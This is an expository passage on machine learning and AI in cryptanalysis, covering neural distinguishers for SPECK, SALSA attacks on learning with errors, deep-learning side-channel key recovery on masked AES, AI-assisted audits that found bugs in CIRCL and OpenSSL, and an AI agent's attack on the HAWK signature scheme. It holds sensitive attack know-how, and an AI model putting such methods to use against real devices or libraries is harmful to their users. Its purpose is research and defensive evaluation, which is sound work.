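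Neural distinguishers cover few rounds because they learn from individual pairs, and a pattern that shows up in one pair out of 2^100 will not occur in any training set. A conventional path through 19 rounds of SPECK128 is still valid, even though it may hold so rarely that an attacker needs an astronomical number of pairs to see it once. A trained network does need very little data during the attack. According to Technology Innovation Institute's *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text* (2021), a conventional distinguisher for seven rounds of the Tiny Encryption Algorithm needed about a million samples for perfect accuracy and a neural one needed 256, but the conventional one could handle more rounds.

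Many later papers report higher accuracies because their networks receive several pairs at once. One network in the review classifies single pairs of seven-round SPECK32/64 with 61.7 percent accuracy, and the same design reaches 72.8 percent when it receives eight pairs together. A plain majority vote over eight separate single-pair verdicts would be right about 74 percent of the time, so the improvement came from having more data, not from any new pattern across the pairs. *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) sorts such inputs into six families, including several pairs with one difference, several differences at once and data from more than one round. The paper argues that comparing networks on the same number of training samples and comparing them on the same number of ciphertexts measure different things and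 may rank the same networks differently. An attacker must collect ciphertexts, so the comparison on equal ciphertexts matters more for security.

Other changes to the input do help. In SPECK, an analyst can compute the previous right half and include it in the input, so the network doesn't have to learn that step. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of which distinguishers a learner can find. They described a broad class of traditional distinguishers as combinations of parities and proved that a learner can find any of them in less than exponential time. They concluded that the right preprocessing should make the task easier, and used such preprocessing to extend the neural distinguisher for SPECK32/64 from eight rounds to nine.

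More computing and better training have helped less. *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, from the Hessian supercomputing centre HKHLR, describes large experiments that a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran in 2025. Using fresh training data in every pass improved accuracy only slightly. Starting with easy eight- and nine-round examples gave an early lead, but at nine rounds the network lost it as soon as the group returned to unfiltered data.

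### Why a person usually picks the difference

Almost all of these networks depend on someone choosing, before training, how the plaintexts will be related. Encryption only reshuffles the possible blocks, so a random plaintext gives a random ciphertext under any cipher, and a network can learn nothing from that ciphertext by itself. A pattern appears only between the encryptions of related plaintexts. For SPECK32/64, the relation can be any of more than four billion input differences. If the choice is poor, the training data look like noise and don't show which difference to try next.

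The difference that starts the most likely path may not train the best network. Benamira and colleagues used a constraint solver to find the most likely five-round path, which starts from the difference 2800/0010 and has a probability of 2^−9. The best path from Gohr's difference has a probability of 2^−13, sixteen times lower. Yet a network trained on 2800/0010 reached 75.9 percent accuracy at five rounds, against 92.9 percent for Gohr's. The researchers attribute this to Gohr's difference having the most likely paths over three or four rounds, which create a strong pattern that the network can still partly detect a round or two later. They recommend choosing the best difference for one or two rounds fewer than the network has to cover.

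Some tools now automate a rule like this. Gohr's own code includes a search that briefly trains a network on a random difference, then uses the network to look for better differences. *Automating Neural Cryptanalysis* (Gerault, 2025) describes functions in the CLAASP library that select the difference and train the network in one pipeline. On SPECK32/64, an automated pipeline matched Gohr's eight-round accuracy. A person still decides that the tool should look for differences. One of the open questions in Gohr's 2019 talk was whether a network could learn from known plaintexts with no chosen relation.

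Designers can use the same networks to compare variants of a cipher. *Further observations on the security of Speck32-like ciphers using machine learning* reports that rotating the right half by three places instead of two makes SPECK32 harder for a neural distinguisher. Such a comparison is a useful quick check, but it covers only the attack that the network learns.

### Learning with errors as a prediction task

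In public-key cryptography, most work with neural networks has aimed at learning with errors (LWE). The attacker receives many samples (a, b), each of which satisfies

b = a·s + e mod q.

This is the earlier set of equations in compact form. Here a is a list of n random numbers, a·s is the sum of its entries times the matching entries of the secret s, e is the small error, and "mod q" means that values wrap around at q. The search version of the problem is to find s. The decision version is only to tell whether the samples have this form or are random, which is the task of a distinguisher.

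With q = 97, a = (12, 80, 45, 3) and e = 2, the secret (1, 0, 1, 0) gives b = 12 + 45 + 2 = 59. The secret (1, 1, 1, 0) gives a sum of 139, which wraps around past 97 to leave b = 139 − 97 = 42. This wrapping makes the problem hard for a neural network.

The type of secret matters as much as n and q. The entries of a general secret can be any number below q. A binary secret contains only 0 and 1, and a ternary one also allows −1. The Hamming weight of a secret is its number of nonzero entries, and a secret with a low Hamming weight is called sparse. Some designers of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, prefer small and sparse secrets because they make computation faster.

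### The SALSA attacks

Emily Wenger and three co-authors introduced the approach in *SALSA* (2022). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict b from a for one fixed secret. The attacker uses these predictions to recover the secret. For a binary secret, the attacker takes a list a and adds q/2 to its i-th entry. This leaves the true b unchanged if the i-th entry of the secret is 0, and moves it by q/2, halfway round the circle of remainders, if that entry is 1. The attacker measures how far the change shifts the model's prediction, averages the shift over many lists, and repeats this for every i. A rough model is enough because averaging brings out the signal. The attacker can then test the resulting guess on the samples, since only the right secret leaves small errors.

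The original attack was a demonstration that worked for up to n = 128 with three nonzero entries in the secret. At n = 128 there are only 341,376 such secrets, so a computer could try them all. The attack also needed millions of samples with the same secret, which a real attacker would not get.

SALSA PICANTE, published in 2023, removed that requirement by processing the samples first. Adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of samples gives a valid new sample with the same secret. A lattice reduction algorithm called BKZ searches for combinations in which the entries of a are small. These combinations have larger errors, because the errors of the original samples add up. PICANTE draws many random subsets from 4n original samples and reduces each one, producing about four million training samples. SALSA VERDE improved the reduction and the method for recovering the secret, and extended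 the attack to ternary and other small secrets. SALSA FRESCA represented each number as a point on a circle, so that q − 1 and 0 are next to each other, as they are in arithmetic modulo q.

| Attack | Dimension n | Size of q | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 2^9 | binary, weight 3 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 2^32 | binary, weight 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 2^41 | binary, weight 63; also ternary |
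| FRESCA (2024) | 1,024 | 2^50 | sparse binary and ternary |

The attacks improved less than the growth in n suggests, because q also grew. A larger q makes the attack easier because the error stays the same size, and so is smaller relative to q, and because the reduction can shrink the entries further. At n = 256 and q of about 2^12, close to the modulus in the current standard, the best machine-learning attacks before 2026 had recovered binary secrets only up to weight 8.

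Niklas Nolte and colleagues later explained this limit. Reduction shrinks only the later entries of a. Nolte's group called the entries of the secret that match the ones that stay large "cruel", and the rest "cool". An attacker who knows the cruel entries can easily find the cool ones. The SALSA attacks had succeeded only when at most three of the cruel entries were nonzero. The group also showed that for such secrets a program can try every possibility for the cruel entries. Their attack, Cool and Cruel, uses no neural network.

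### Why gradient descent struggles with wrapping sums

Gradient descent trains a network by small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its average error. It fails when a nearly correct solution has no lower error than a wrong one. The standard example is learning the parity of an unknown subset of n random bits. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that uses all the right bits except one is correct exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss. Gohr mentioned the parity of a 64-bit number as a simple problem on which naive machine learning fails.

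The gradient contains very little information about which parity the network is being trained to learn. When training minimises the squared error, the target affects the gradient only through the average, over all inputs, of the target multiplied by g, where g describes how the network's output changes with its parameters. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n parities of n bits therefore add up to at most the mean square of g. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared correlation is at most 1/2^n of the mean square of g. With 64 bits, the useful signal is typically about 2^−32 of the size of g. The random noise in an average over N examples is about 1/√N of the size of g, so training would need around 2^64 examples to detect the signal.

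*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) extends this kind of result to multiplication with wrapping, where the simple argument does not apply because the possible targets are not exactly uncorrelated. As a number *a* runs from 0 to *q*, its product with a secret *s* wraps around *s* times, so a plot of the result looks like a saw blade with *s* teeth. For most secrets the teeth are very narrow, and the teeth for a slightly wrong guess soon stop lining up with the true ones. The gradient is then almost the same whatever the secret is, which researchers call a barren plateau.

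Sparse secrets avoid this problem for two reasons. First, there are far fewer of them, so each can have a larger effect on the gradient. Only 41,664 parities involve exactly three of 64 bits, so by the same calculation the average squared correlation can be as high as one part in 41,664, which a million examples can reveal. Second, a sum with few terms wraps less often, and after lattice reduction most of its terms are small. As long as the sum does not wrap, b is an ordinary weighted sum of the entries of a plus some noise, and a model that has found some of the weights predicts b better than one that has found none.

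This difficulty applies to networks as people normally train them, not to everything that gradients can do. *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, Malach and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who never sees a sample and can only request gradients averaged over all of them. With specially built loss functions, the attacker can learn whether zero, one or several samples begin with a given string of bits, and so reconstruct the entire data set piece by piece. Any classical attack can then run on the result with little extra computation. The proof requires exact gradients and very artificial queries, and the researchers note that it may not reflect common practice. It rules out one general reason for pessimism but does not provide a better attack.

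### Larger data sets and repeated examples

In the newest work, *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) got past the limit of three cruel entries by using far more training data and showing the network the same examples many times. François Charton and Julia Kempe had earlier found that transformers learn multiplication modulo 67 perfectly from a small set of repeated examples, but usually fail with a large set shown only once.

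In a test with n = 64 and no lattice reduction, the network recovered secrets of weight 3 from a million examples without repetition. For weight 6 with errors present, it needed 50 million examples, each repeated 20 times. Repetition also helped on reduced data. With n = 256 and q of about 2^20, the network recovered three of four secrets with four cruel entries after seeing 400 million examples once, and all four secrets after seeing them twice. The team also improved the recovery of the cool entries with stepwise regression, a statistical method that adds or removes one variable at a time.

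Together these changes raised the number of nonzero cruel entries the attack could handle to eight. At n = 512 and q of about 2^41, the heaviest binary secret it recovered had weight 75, up from 63. At n = 256 and q of about 2^20, the maximum weight rose from 33 to 70. A typical secret of the same weight may still be out of reach. In the second case, 34 of the 256 positions are cruel, so a secret of weight 70 has about nine nonzero cruel entries on average, one more than the attack has ever handled. At n = 512 and the smaller modulus of 2^28, the heaviest secret the new attack recovered had weight 12, the same as for Cool and Cruel.

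Generating the reduced data took about 42 million processor hours, or nearly 4,800 years on one processor, and training one model took about five days on one graphics card. At n = 512, reduction takes about a minute per sample. The team therefore ran many of the largest experiments on synthetic samples with the same spread of values, after checking that these gave the same success rates as real ones. An attacker would have to produce real samples, and producing 400 million would take almost seven million processor hours.

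### How far away ML-KEM is

ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard NIST published in 2024, is based on a scheme called Kyber. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested four attacks on its parameters, but with artificially sparse secrets. For the smallest version, SALSA and Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. The classical uSVP attack, which looks for the secret as the shortest vector in a lattice, recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. A meet-in-the-middle attack, which stores a table of partial guesses and matches them against others, took less than an hour but solved only the decision problem, and only for secrets with up to 4 nonzero entries.

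The neural attack therefore beat two classical methods on sparse secrets, but so did Cool and Cruel, which needs no training. Both of the more successful attacks work best on sparse secrets, while uSVP gains little from them. Shafran and colleagues say it is still unclear whether machine learning has an advantage over classical attacks. In the benchmark, the attacks also recovered secrets with many more nonzero entries when a poor random number generator produced the lists a.

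Real ML-KEM secrets have far more nonzero entries than these. The smallest version has 512 secret entries between −3 and 3, and each is zero with probability 20/64, so about 352 are nonzero on average. The chance that a properly generated secret has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is about 2^−773, so in practice no user will ever draw one. The modulus q is 3,329, slightly under 2^12, which is in the range where reduction helps least. Before any reduction, the sum a·s has a standard deviation of 8q, so it wraps around many times in most samples and leaves a network almost nothing to learn from. The larger versions of ML-KEM have 768 and 1,024 secret entries, of which 480 and 640 are nonzero on average.

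Homomorphic encryption has a smaller margin against this kind of attack. Some proposed schemes use secrets with only 64 nonzero entries among 16,384. The SALSA attacks have already handled secrets with that many nonzero entries, though so far only in dimensions at most one-sixteenth as large.

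## Finding flaws in implementations: power measurements and source code

A cipher with a sound design can still leak its key when it is implemented in a chip or a program. The AES standard specifies how to turn one block of data into another, but a chip that runs AES also draws current, gives off radio waves and takes time, and all of these can depend on the key. A program can contain a mistake that makes a sound cipher insecure. Evaluators therefore examine the device and the code as well as the design, and they now rely partly on neural networks for devices and language models for code.

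### From power measurements to a key

The transistors in a chip use energy when they switch, so the chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. A side-channel attack uses physical effects like this to recover a secret. The attacker records the power during one encryption as a long series of measurements, called a trace. A single trace is usually too noisy to interpret by eye.

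In a profiled attack, the attacker first practises on a copy of the target that has a known key. The attacker records a trace each time the copy encrypts one of many known plaintexts. For each trace, the attacker also calculates a value that the chip must have handled during the encryption, usually the output of one S-box in the first round. In AES, this value depends on only one byte of the plaintext and one byte of the key. The attacker then trains a network to predict, from a trace, the probability of each of the 256 possible values.

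Next, the attacker records traces from the real target, knowing the plaintexts but not the key. Each of the 256 guesses for a key byte implies a particular S-box output for each trace, and the guess's score for that trace is the probability the network gave that output. The attacker multiplies each guess's scores over all traces, and the guess with the highest product fits best. In practice the attacker adds logarithms, because a product of many small probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The attacker handles the 16 key bytes separately, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to score instead of 2^128 keys.

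Suppose the first plaintext byte is 00 (all bytes here are in hexadecimal). The key guess 2b then implies the S-box output f1, the guess 7e implies f3, and the guess 15 implies 59. If the network gives f1 a probability of 1/128, the guess 2b scores log₂(1/128) = −7. The next plaintext byte is different, so each guess implies a new output. Invented scores for three traces might look like this:

| | Guess 2b | Guess 7e | Guess 15 |
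|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | −7 | −5 | −8 |
| Trace 2 | −6 | −8 | −7 |
| Trace 3 | −6 | −8 | −9 |
| Total | −19 | −21 | −24 |

After one trace, 7e leads. After two, 7e and 2b are tied, and after three, 2b leads by 2, so it is four times as likely as 7e if both were equally likely at the start. A wrong guess can score well on one trace by chance, but it implies different outputs on the others, so the right key eventually takes the lead if the network has learned anything useful about the value.

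The result of an attack depends partly on chance, so researchers repeat it on many random selections of traces and average the rank of the correct key. This average is called the guessing entropy. For one key byte, it starts at about 128 and falls to 1 when the correct key always ranks first. *Double Strike* (2026), a paper about attacks on a neural network's stored weights, expresses the attacker's average effort in bits. On that scale, a rank of 128 is 7 bits and a rank of 1 is 0 bits.

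### How many traces an attack needs

Designers often protect chips with masking. To hide a sensitive byte v, the chip draws a fresh random byte r for every encryption and handles r and v XOR r separately, never v itself. Each of these two values is random by itself, so no single moment in the trace depends on v. An attacker has to combine measurements from two moments. A neural network can learn how to combine them from labelled examples, even if nobody knows where in the trace the two moments are.

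Researchers usually test such attacks on ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic measurements of a masked AES-128 implementation from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025) describes two versions. The fixed-key version has 50,000 traces for training and 10,000 for the attack, each 700 measurements long. The variable-key version has 200,000 traces for training and 100,000 for the attack, each 1,400 measurements long.

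These short traces are extracts from much longer recordings. *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, 2026) uses the full recordings. Its network is a standard transformer with new input and output layers, and it predicts all 16 S-box outputs at once. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card. Gammell and Roy compared it with two networks from a 2022 study by Guilherme Perin, Lichao Wu and Stjepan Picek: a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all along the trace, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The table gives the number of traces each network needed to find a key byte, for 14 of the 16 bytes.

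| Network | Fixed key: average | Fixed key: worst byte | Variable key: average | Variable key: worst byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (2022) | over 2,143 | over 3,000 | 4.6 | 19 |
| Multilayer perceptron (2022) | 5.6 | 20 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Transformer (2026) | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With variable keys, the transformer identified one of the bytes correctly from a single trace 99.97 percent of the time. If all 16 bytes reached that accuracy, the whole key would be correct at least 99.5 percent of the time, because the error rates would add up to at most 0.48 percent (16 × 0.03).

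ASCAD is an easy target by current standards. Its masking uses a single random byte for each sensitive value. Splitting the value into more random parts makes the attacker combine measurements from more moments, each with its own noise. Gammell and Roy tested only the basic, single-byte kind of masking. For comparison, *Double Strike* used a conventional statistical attack on a protected neural network, with five sets of 50,000 traces, and assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier weights before attacking the next.

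Machine learning has also succeeded in contests to attack other protected devices. In 2018, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), where Gohr worked, entered a challenge to recover an AES key from power traces. According to BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography*, its team won two categories by combining a neural network with a SAT solver. In 2020, an extended version of the network won every prize awarded in a challenge on Clyde-128, a lightweight cipher with special protection against side-channel attacks. BSI finds that machine learning generally works best when combined with expert knowledge of where a device is likely to leak information.

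Some attacks, called non-profiled, do not need the practice device. A common method labels the target's own traces according to each key guess and trains a separate network on each set of labels. Only the right guess gives labels that match what the chip did, so its network trains best. In *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM*, Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, reports breaking the reference implementation of ML-KEM with a non-profiled attack that also needed no model of how the device leaks.

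### Testing for leaks and certifying devices

An evaluator can check whether a chip leaks without recovering its key. Conventionally, the evaluator records one group of power traces with a fixed plaintext and another with random plaintexts, then uses a t-test to compare the two groups' averages at each moment. A difference too large to be chance means the power depends on the data. Masking defeats the simplest version of this test, because the two groups have the same average at any single moment. The evaluator then has to test combinations of moments, and a trace of 100,000 measurements contains about five billion pairs.

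Deep-learning leakage assessment uses a classifier for this search. The evaluator trains a network to tell the two groups apart and tests it on new traces, as with Gohr's distinguisher but with power traces in place of ciphertexts. On 10,000 new traces, guessing would get about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50. If the network gets 5,250 right, the chip almost certainly leaks, because guessing would do that well only roughly once in three million tests. *DL-LA* (Moos, Wegener and Moradi, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on chips running the PRESENT cipher with up-to-date countermeasures. The method outperformed the t-test and a similar chi-squared test in every case, and the evaluator did not have to know where the leak was or how many moments it involved.

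Such a test can reveal a leak too weak for any practical attack, so certification also has to account for how much effort an attack would take. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to calculate a rating for an attack and includes side-channel attacks among its examples. It also gives guidance on "open samples", specially prepared chips that give evaluators more access than customers have. An open sample can serve as the practice device in a profiled attack, but an ordinary copy of the chip is enough if the evaluator knows or can set its key.

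Germany's BSI publishes *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance* as part of AIS 46, its guidance for evaluating and certifying implementations, which also includes guides on RSA and elliptic curves. BSI says the machine-learning guideline will also serve as a basis for future evaluations. One reason to require such tests is that machine learning can easily bypass some countermeasures that resist conventional methods, as Lichao Wu notes in a doctoral thesis.

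### When a network finds no leak

The ASCAD results show that a failed attack can be misleading. On the fixed-key data, the convolutional network had still not found its worst byte after 3,000 traces. An evaluator who stopped there might have passed the chip, although the multilayer perceptron in the same study needed at most 20 traces for any byte. Gammell and Roy warn against crediting their success to the transformer design, since the comparison did not control for computing power or tuning, and their network was also trained on longer traces.

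The choice of label matters too. On data from the 2018 challenge, their transformer did poorly when they trained it to predict the S-box output as a single value, so they used a method that predicts its individual bits. Many researchers crop each trace to about 1 percent, around the place where they expect the leak, and so discard any leak from an unexpected instruction elsewhere. Some chips insert random delays, which move the same operation to a different place in each trace, and a network trained on aligned traces may fail on these.

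Another problem is that two copies of a chip differ slightly, as do the probes and their positions. *Mind the Portability* (2020) points out that researchers commonly profile and attack the same device, although a real attacker would have to profile a different one. It also shows that two sets of traces can look similar on a standard measure of leakage and still give very different attack results. Published trace counts may therefore make an attack look easier than it is in practice. An evaluator who profiles one chip and fails to attack another may have failed only because the chips differ.

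A designer could deliberately mislead the network. Suppose a chip uses masking to protect encryption with the real key while processing a decoy key without protection. If the practice device always pairs the same two keys, the network can predict the training labels from the decoy's strong signal, so it learns that signal. On a target with a different pair, it predicts the wrong key. An evaluator who knows the design can look for the masked key directly, or profile with several decoys.

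Researchers have tried to make the outcome depend less on the evaluator's skill. Wu's thesis proposes two automated searches for a suitable network. *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* suggests asking how few measurements and how little tuning an attack needs, because researchers have already explored in depth whether attacks can break the target at all. A successful attack needs no qualifications about skill, measurements or tuning, because anyone can check the recovered key by encrypting a known plaintext with it.

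### Seven bugs in a Cloudflare library

Most software uses cryptography through shared libraries, so one mistake in a library can affect thousands of programs. A patch can fix such a mistake, but not the weaknesses in the schemes themselves that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports. Ordinary tests often miss implementation mistakes because they check that the program gives a legitimate user the right answer, which insecure code can also do.

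In July 2026 the auditing firm zkSecurity published *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), which describes how the firm used language models to scan CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography. In one set-up the models had only a simple prompt, and in the other they also had "skills", instructions that the firm's experts maintain. The scans produced many candidate bugs. People at zkSecurity checked whether each was real and exploitable, simplified the demonstration code where necessary and reported the results to Cloudflare. Seven bugs were worth publishing, and Cloudflare has fixed them all.

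| Part of the library | Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with a shared key | Rounding large numbers produces wrong key shares | Critical | Low |
| Proof of equal exponents | The prover can choose the security parameter and forge a proof | High | Low |
| BLS combined signatures | No check that the signed messages differ | Medium | High |
| Proof of equal exponents | A lost minus sign lets a false claim pass | High | Low |
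| HPKE encryption | The code accepts a missing shared key | Medium | Medium |
| RSA with a shared key | Overflow and rounding corrupt signatures | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption | Any user's key opens any message | Critical | Critical |

The last bug shows why testing can miss such errors. Attribute-based encryption locks a message with a rule, such as "works in the USA AND works in finance", and only users whose attributes satisfy the rule should be able to read it. To enforce an AND, the code should split a secret number into two random-looking parts, one for each condition, so 9 might become 4 and 5. CIRCL's code generated a random part but then overwrote it, giving 9 to the first condition and 0 to the second. The parts still added up to 9, so every authorised user could decrypt the message and nothing seemed wrong.

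The mistake was so damaging because another part of CIRCL wrapped every rule, for extra security, in an outer AND whose first condition was a "wildcard" that every user's key satisfies. That condition received the whole secret, so anyone with a key could read every message. Chaliasos and Pham say that many language models find the faulty line but classify it as untidy code. The firm's audit agent, zkao, identified the consequence, and the fix took one line of code.

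The lost minus sign flaw also combined two steps that are harmless separately. CIRCL dropped the sign of a number before hashing it, and a later calculation cancelled the sign whenever a random challenge was even. An attacker could therefore turn about half of all honest proofs into accepted proofs of a false statement.

The models judged severity badly, rating four bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. Cloudflare's ratings aren't an absolute standard either, because its bounty programme considers the effect on its own live services. Cloudflare gave the forgeable proof a low rating even though the proof offered no security, and another company using the same code might be seriously exposed.

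### How much checking the candidates need

zkSecurity sells zkao, so its claims about the tool deserve more caution than the bugs themselves. Anyone can inspect the fixes in CIRCL's public code, and Cloudflare set its severity ratings independently. The firm also reports that the current zkao consistently finds all seven bugs. That is weaker evidence, because the firm uses these experiments to build the tool's benchmark and already knew the answers. zkao found only the attribute-based encryption bug first. Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the others and GPT-5.3 one, which someone else had already reported.

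The firm's scans of more than 200 cryptographic projects produced over a thousand candidate flaws, and expert checking became the bottleneck. Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem*, which covers software around a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, also reports rejecting many duplicates and false positives. Axiom, another company with an AI auditor, has its agents discard weak candidates and write a working exploit for the rest. The agents can consult a database of real flaws and past false alarms. A working exploit shows that the code misbehaves, but someone still has to decide whether any real application uses the code in that way.

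Results also change with the model. In the first CIRCL scans, Opus 4.6 discovered bugs and GPT-5.3 mostly confirmed them. A few weeks later, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the roles were nearly reversed. A clean scan can therefore go out of date quickly, and zkSecurity's *zkao* advertises automatic re-scans whenever models improve.

Library maintainers, who have no such product to sell, have confirmed many findings. WolfSSL's developers report in *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* that Anthropic's model found flaws in their library, which has about two million lines of code. The flaws led to eight entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and a new release. The developers were already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other models, none of which had found these flaws.

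OpenSSL is one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists twelve flaws published on 27 January 2026 and credits researchers at the security company AISLE with finding all of them, one jointly with an outside researcher. AISLE says its autonomous analyser discovered them. OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low. The most serious lets an oversized field in an encrypted message overwrite memory before the program has checked any key, which might allow an attacker to run code. In another, a low-level encryption routine can leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted. None of the twelve affects OpenSSL's FIPS module, which contains its government-approved algorithms. Most are in the code that reads files, certificates and messages, rather than in the cryptography itself.

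In April 2026 OpenSSL fixed another flaw, this one in code for running AES on certain processors. It could only crash a program, and only in rare conditions. AISLE and Anthropic had found it independently. If two teams of defenders can find the same bug, an attacker with similar tools may find it too, so maintainers have limited time to release a fix.

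## Language-model agents that devise attacks

The agents that look for coding mistakes can also look for flaws in the mathematics of a scheme. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command or some code, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had devised in this way, one on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and one on seven-round AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that running the model cost about $100,000 for each attack.

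### The working loop

For the attack on HAWK, several copies of the model, called workers, shared a closed computing environment with mathematical software and access to published papers. They began with a long literature review, then proposed ideas, worked out the mathematics, ran computational experiments and sent one another messages. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two workers looked into the idea that became the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed. The model then wrote a program that carries out the whole attack, recovering the private key from the public key. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours.

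Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), a record that the model edited for clarity, describes the AES set-up in more detail. The worker that had the main idea had the role of "inventor" and was given 30 processor cores and 24 hours. It could read a table of the best published attacks, seven proved facts about reduced-round AES, and the notes and critiques of earlier workers. The earlier workers had tried about 200 attack variants on six rounds, and none improved on the best published attack.

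The set-up counted an earlier result as validated only if it held for all three random keys tested. To test a key recovery, a worker could submit guesses to a program that held the secret key and answered yes or no, but only 16 times, too few to help in a search. Each worker also had to name the published attack that beat its own, or compare its result with every attack on the list before reporting that none did.

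The earlier workers mostly left records of approaches that had failed. One had proved that a family of seven-round attacks requires at least as much computation as trying every key. Another had found a mistake in its own instructions, which listed the complexity of a known attack as 2^69 when it was about 2^120.

### The problem behind HAWK

HAWK is a lattice scheme, but it doesn't rely on learning with errors. A lattice is a grid of points, and many different sets of arrows, called bases, generate the same one. For example, adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of the arrows u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1) reaches every point in the ordinary square grid.

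Suppose someone publishes only the squared lengths of these arrows, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, which fixes the angle between them. To recover the square grid, an attacker has to find combinations of u and v that are perpendicular and have length 1. Here u − v and 2v − u work. The squared length of u − v, for example, is 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. Finding a rotation that matches one lattice with another is called the lattice isomorphism problem. It is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient general method in the 1,024 dimensions of HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use.

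HAWK's private key is a basis of the square grid, and its public key is a table of the basis vectors' lengths and the angles between them. Anyone who finds a basis with the same table can forge signatures. The designers gave the grid extra algebraic structure to keep keys short.

An automorphism is a symmetry of a lattice, meaning a rotation or reflection that moves every grid point onto a grid point. For example, reflecting the square grid in its diagonal leaves only the points on the diagonal in place, and these form a lattice with half as many dimensions. HAWK's algebraic structure makes some symmetries public, but these "trivial" ones do not help an attacker. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) shows that an attacker who knew any other symmetry could move the search to a lattice with at most half the dimensions. Since the search time grows exponentially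 with the dimension, this would halve the number of security bits. Pulles (2025) presented the result at NIST's standardization conference that September. According to The Hacker News (2026), the two researchers said at the time that the result did not affect HAWK, because an attack still needed the symmetry.

### The missing symmetry

Mythos Preview found a way to compute one from the public key. The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power. Applying this change to the private basis B gives a second basis, and the matrix V transforms B into the second. Although V is defined using the private basis, Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can calculate from the public key. For HAWK-512, the solutions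 to these equations form a lattice with only 512 dimensions, and V is one of its 514 shortest vectors.

This new lattice is almost a square grid, except that nearly half of its directions are stretched by a factor of √2, so Léo Ducas's method for square grids works on it with some adaptation. The method finds all the shortest vectors by solving a series of smaller shortest-vector problems in at most 257 dimensions, whereas the best previous attack had to work in 452. A parity test then identifies V up to its sign, V gives the symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method leads to a working key. Every comparable earlier attack that Straznickas and Weis know of used a different change of sign, complex conjugation, which in this construction gives a lattice 1.5 times as large.

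The table gives the estimated number of elementary logic operations needed to recover a key. The last column relies on the same kind of heuristic estimate that HAWK's designers used.

| Version | Previous best attack | New attack, proven bound | New attack, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^80.8 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^146.5 |

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The heuristic estimates are roughly consistent with this, but the proven bound for HAWK-512 is a drop of 42 bits out of 150. In either case, the attack still takes far too much computation for anyone to use it on a real HAWK key, and that computation still grows exponentially with key size.

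The designers had also published a weakened version, HAWK-256, as a target for cryptanalysts. Anthropic says the expected work to attack it fell from 2^64 to 2^38. (Straznickas and Weis's own table starts from 2^62 and counts a single run of the main subroutine.) Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server. Every attempt succeeded, and HAWK's reference software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. They have not tried the attack on HAWK-512.

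### HAWK leaves the competition

On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had listed HAWK as the only remaining candidate based on lattices. In its report on the previous round, NIST had encouraged more analysis of the lattice isomorphism problem in HAWK's setting and noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" there.

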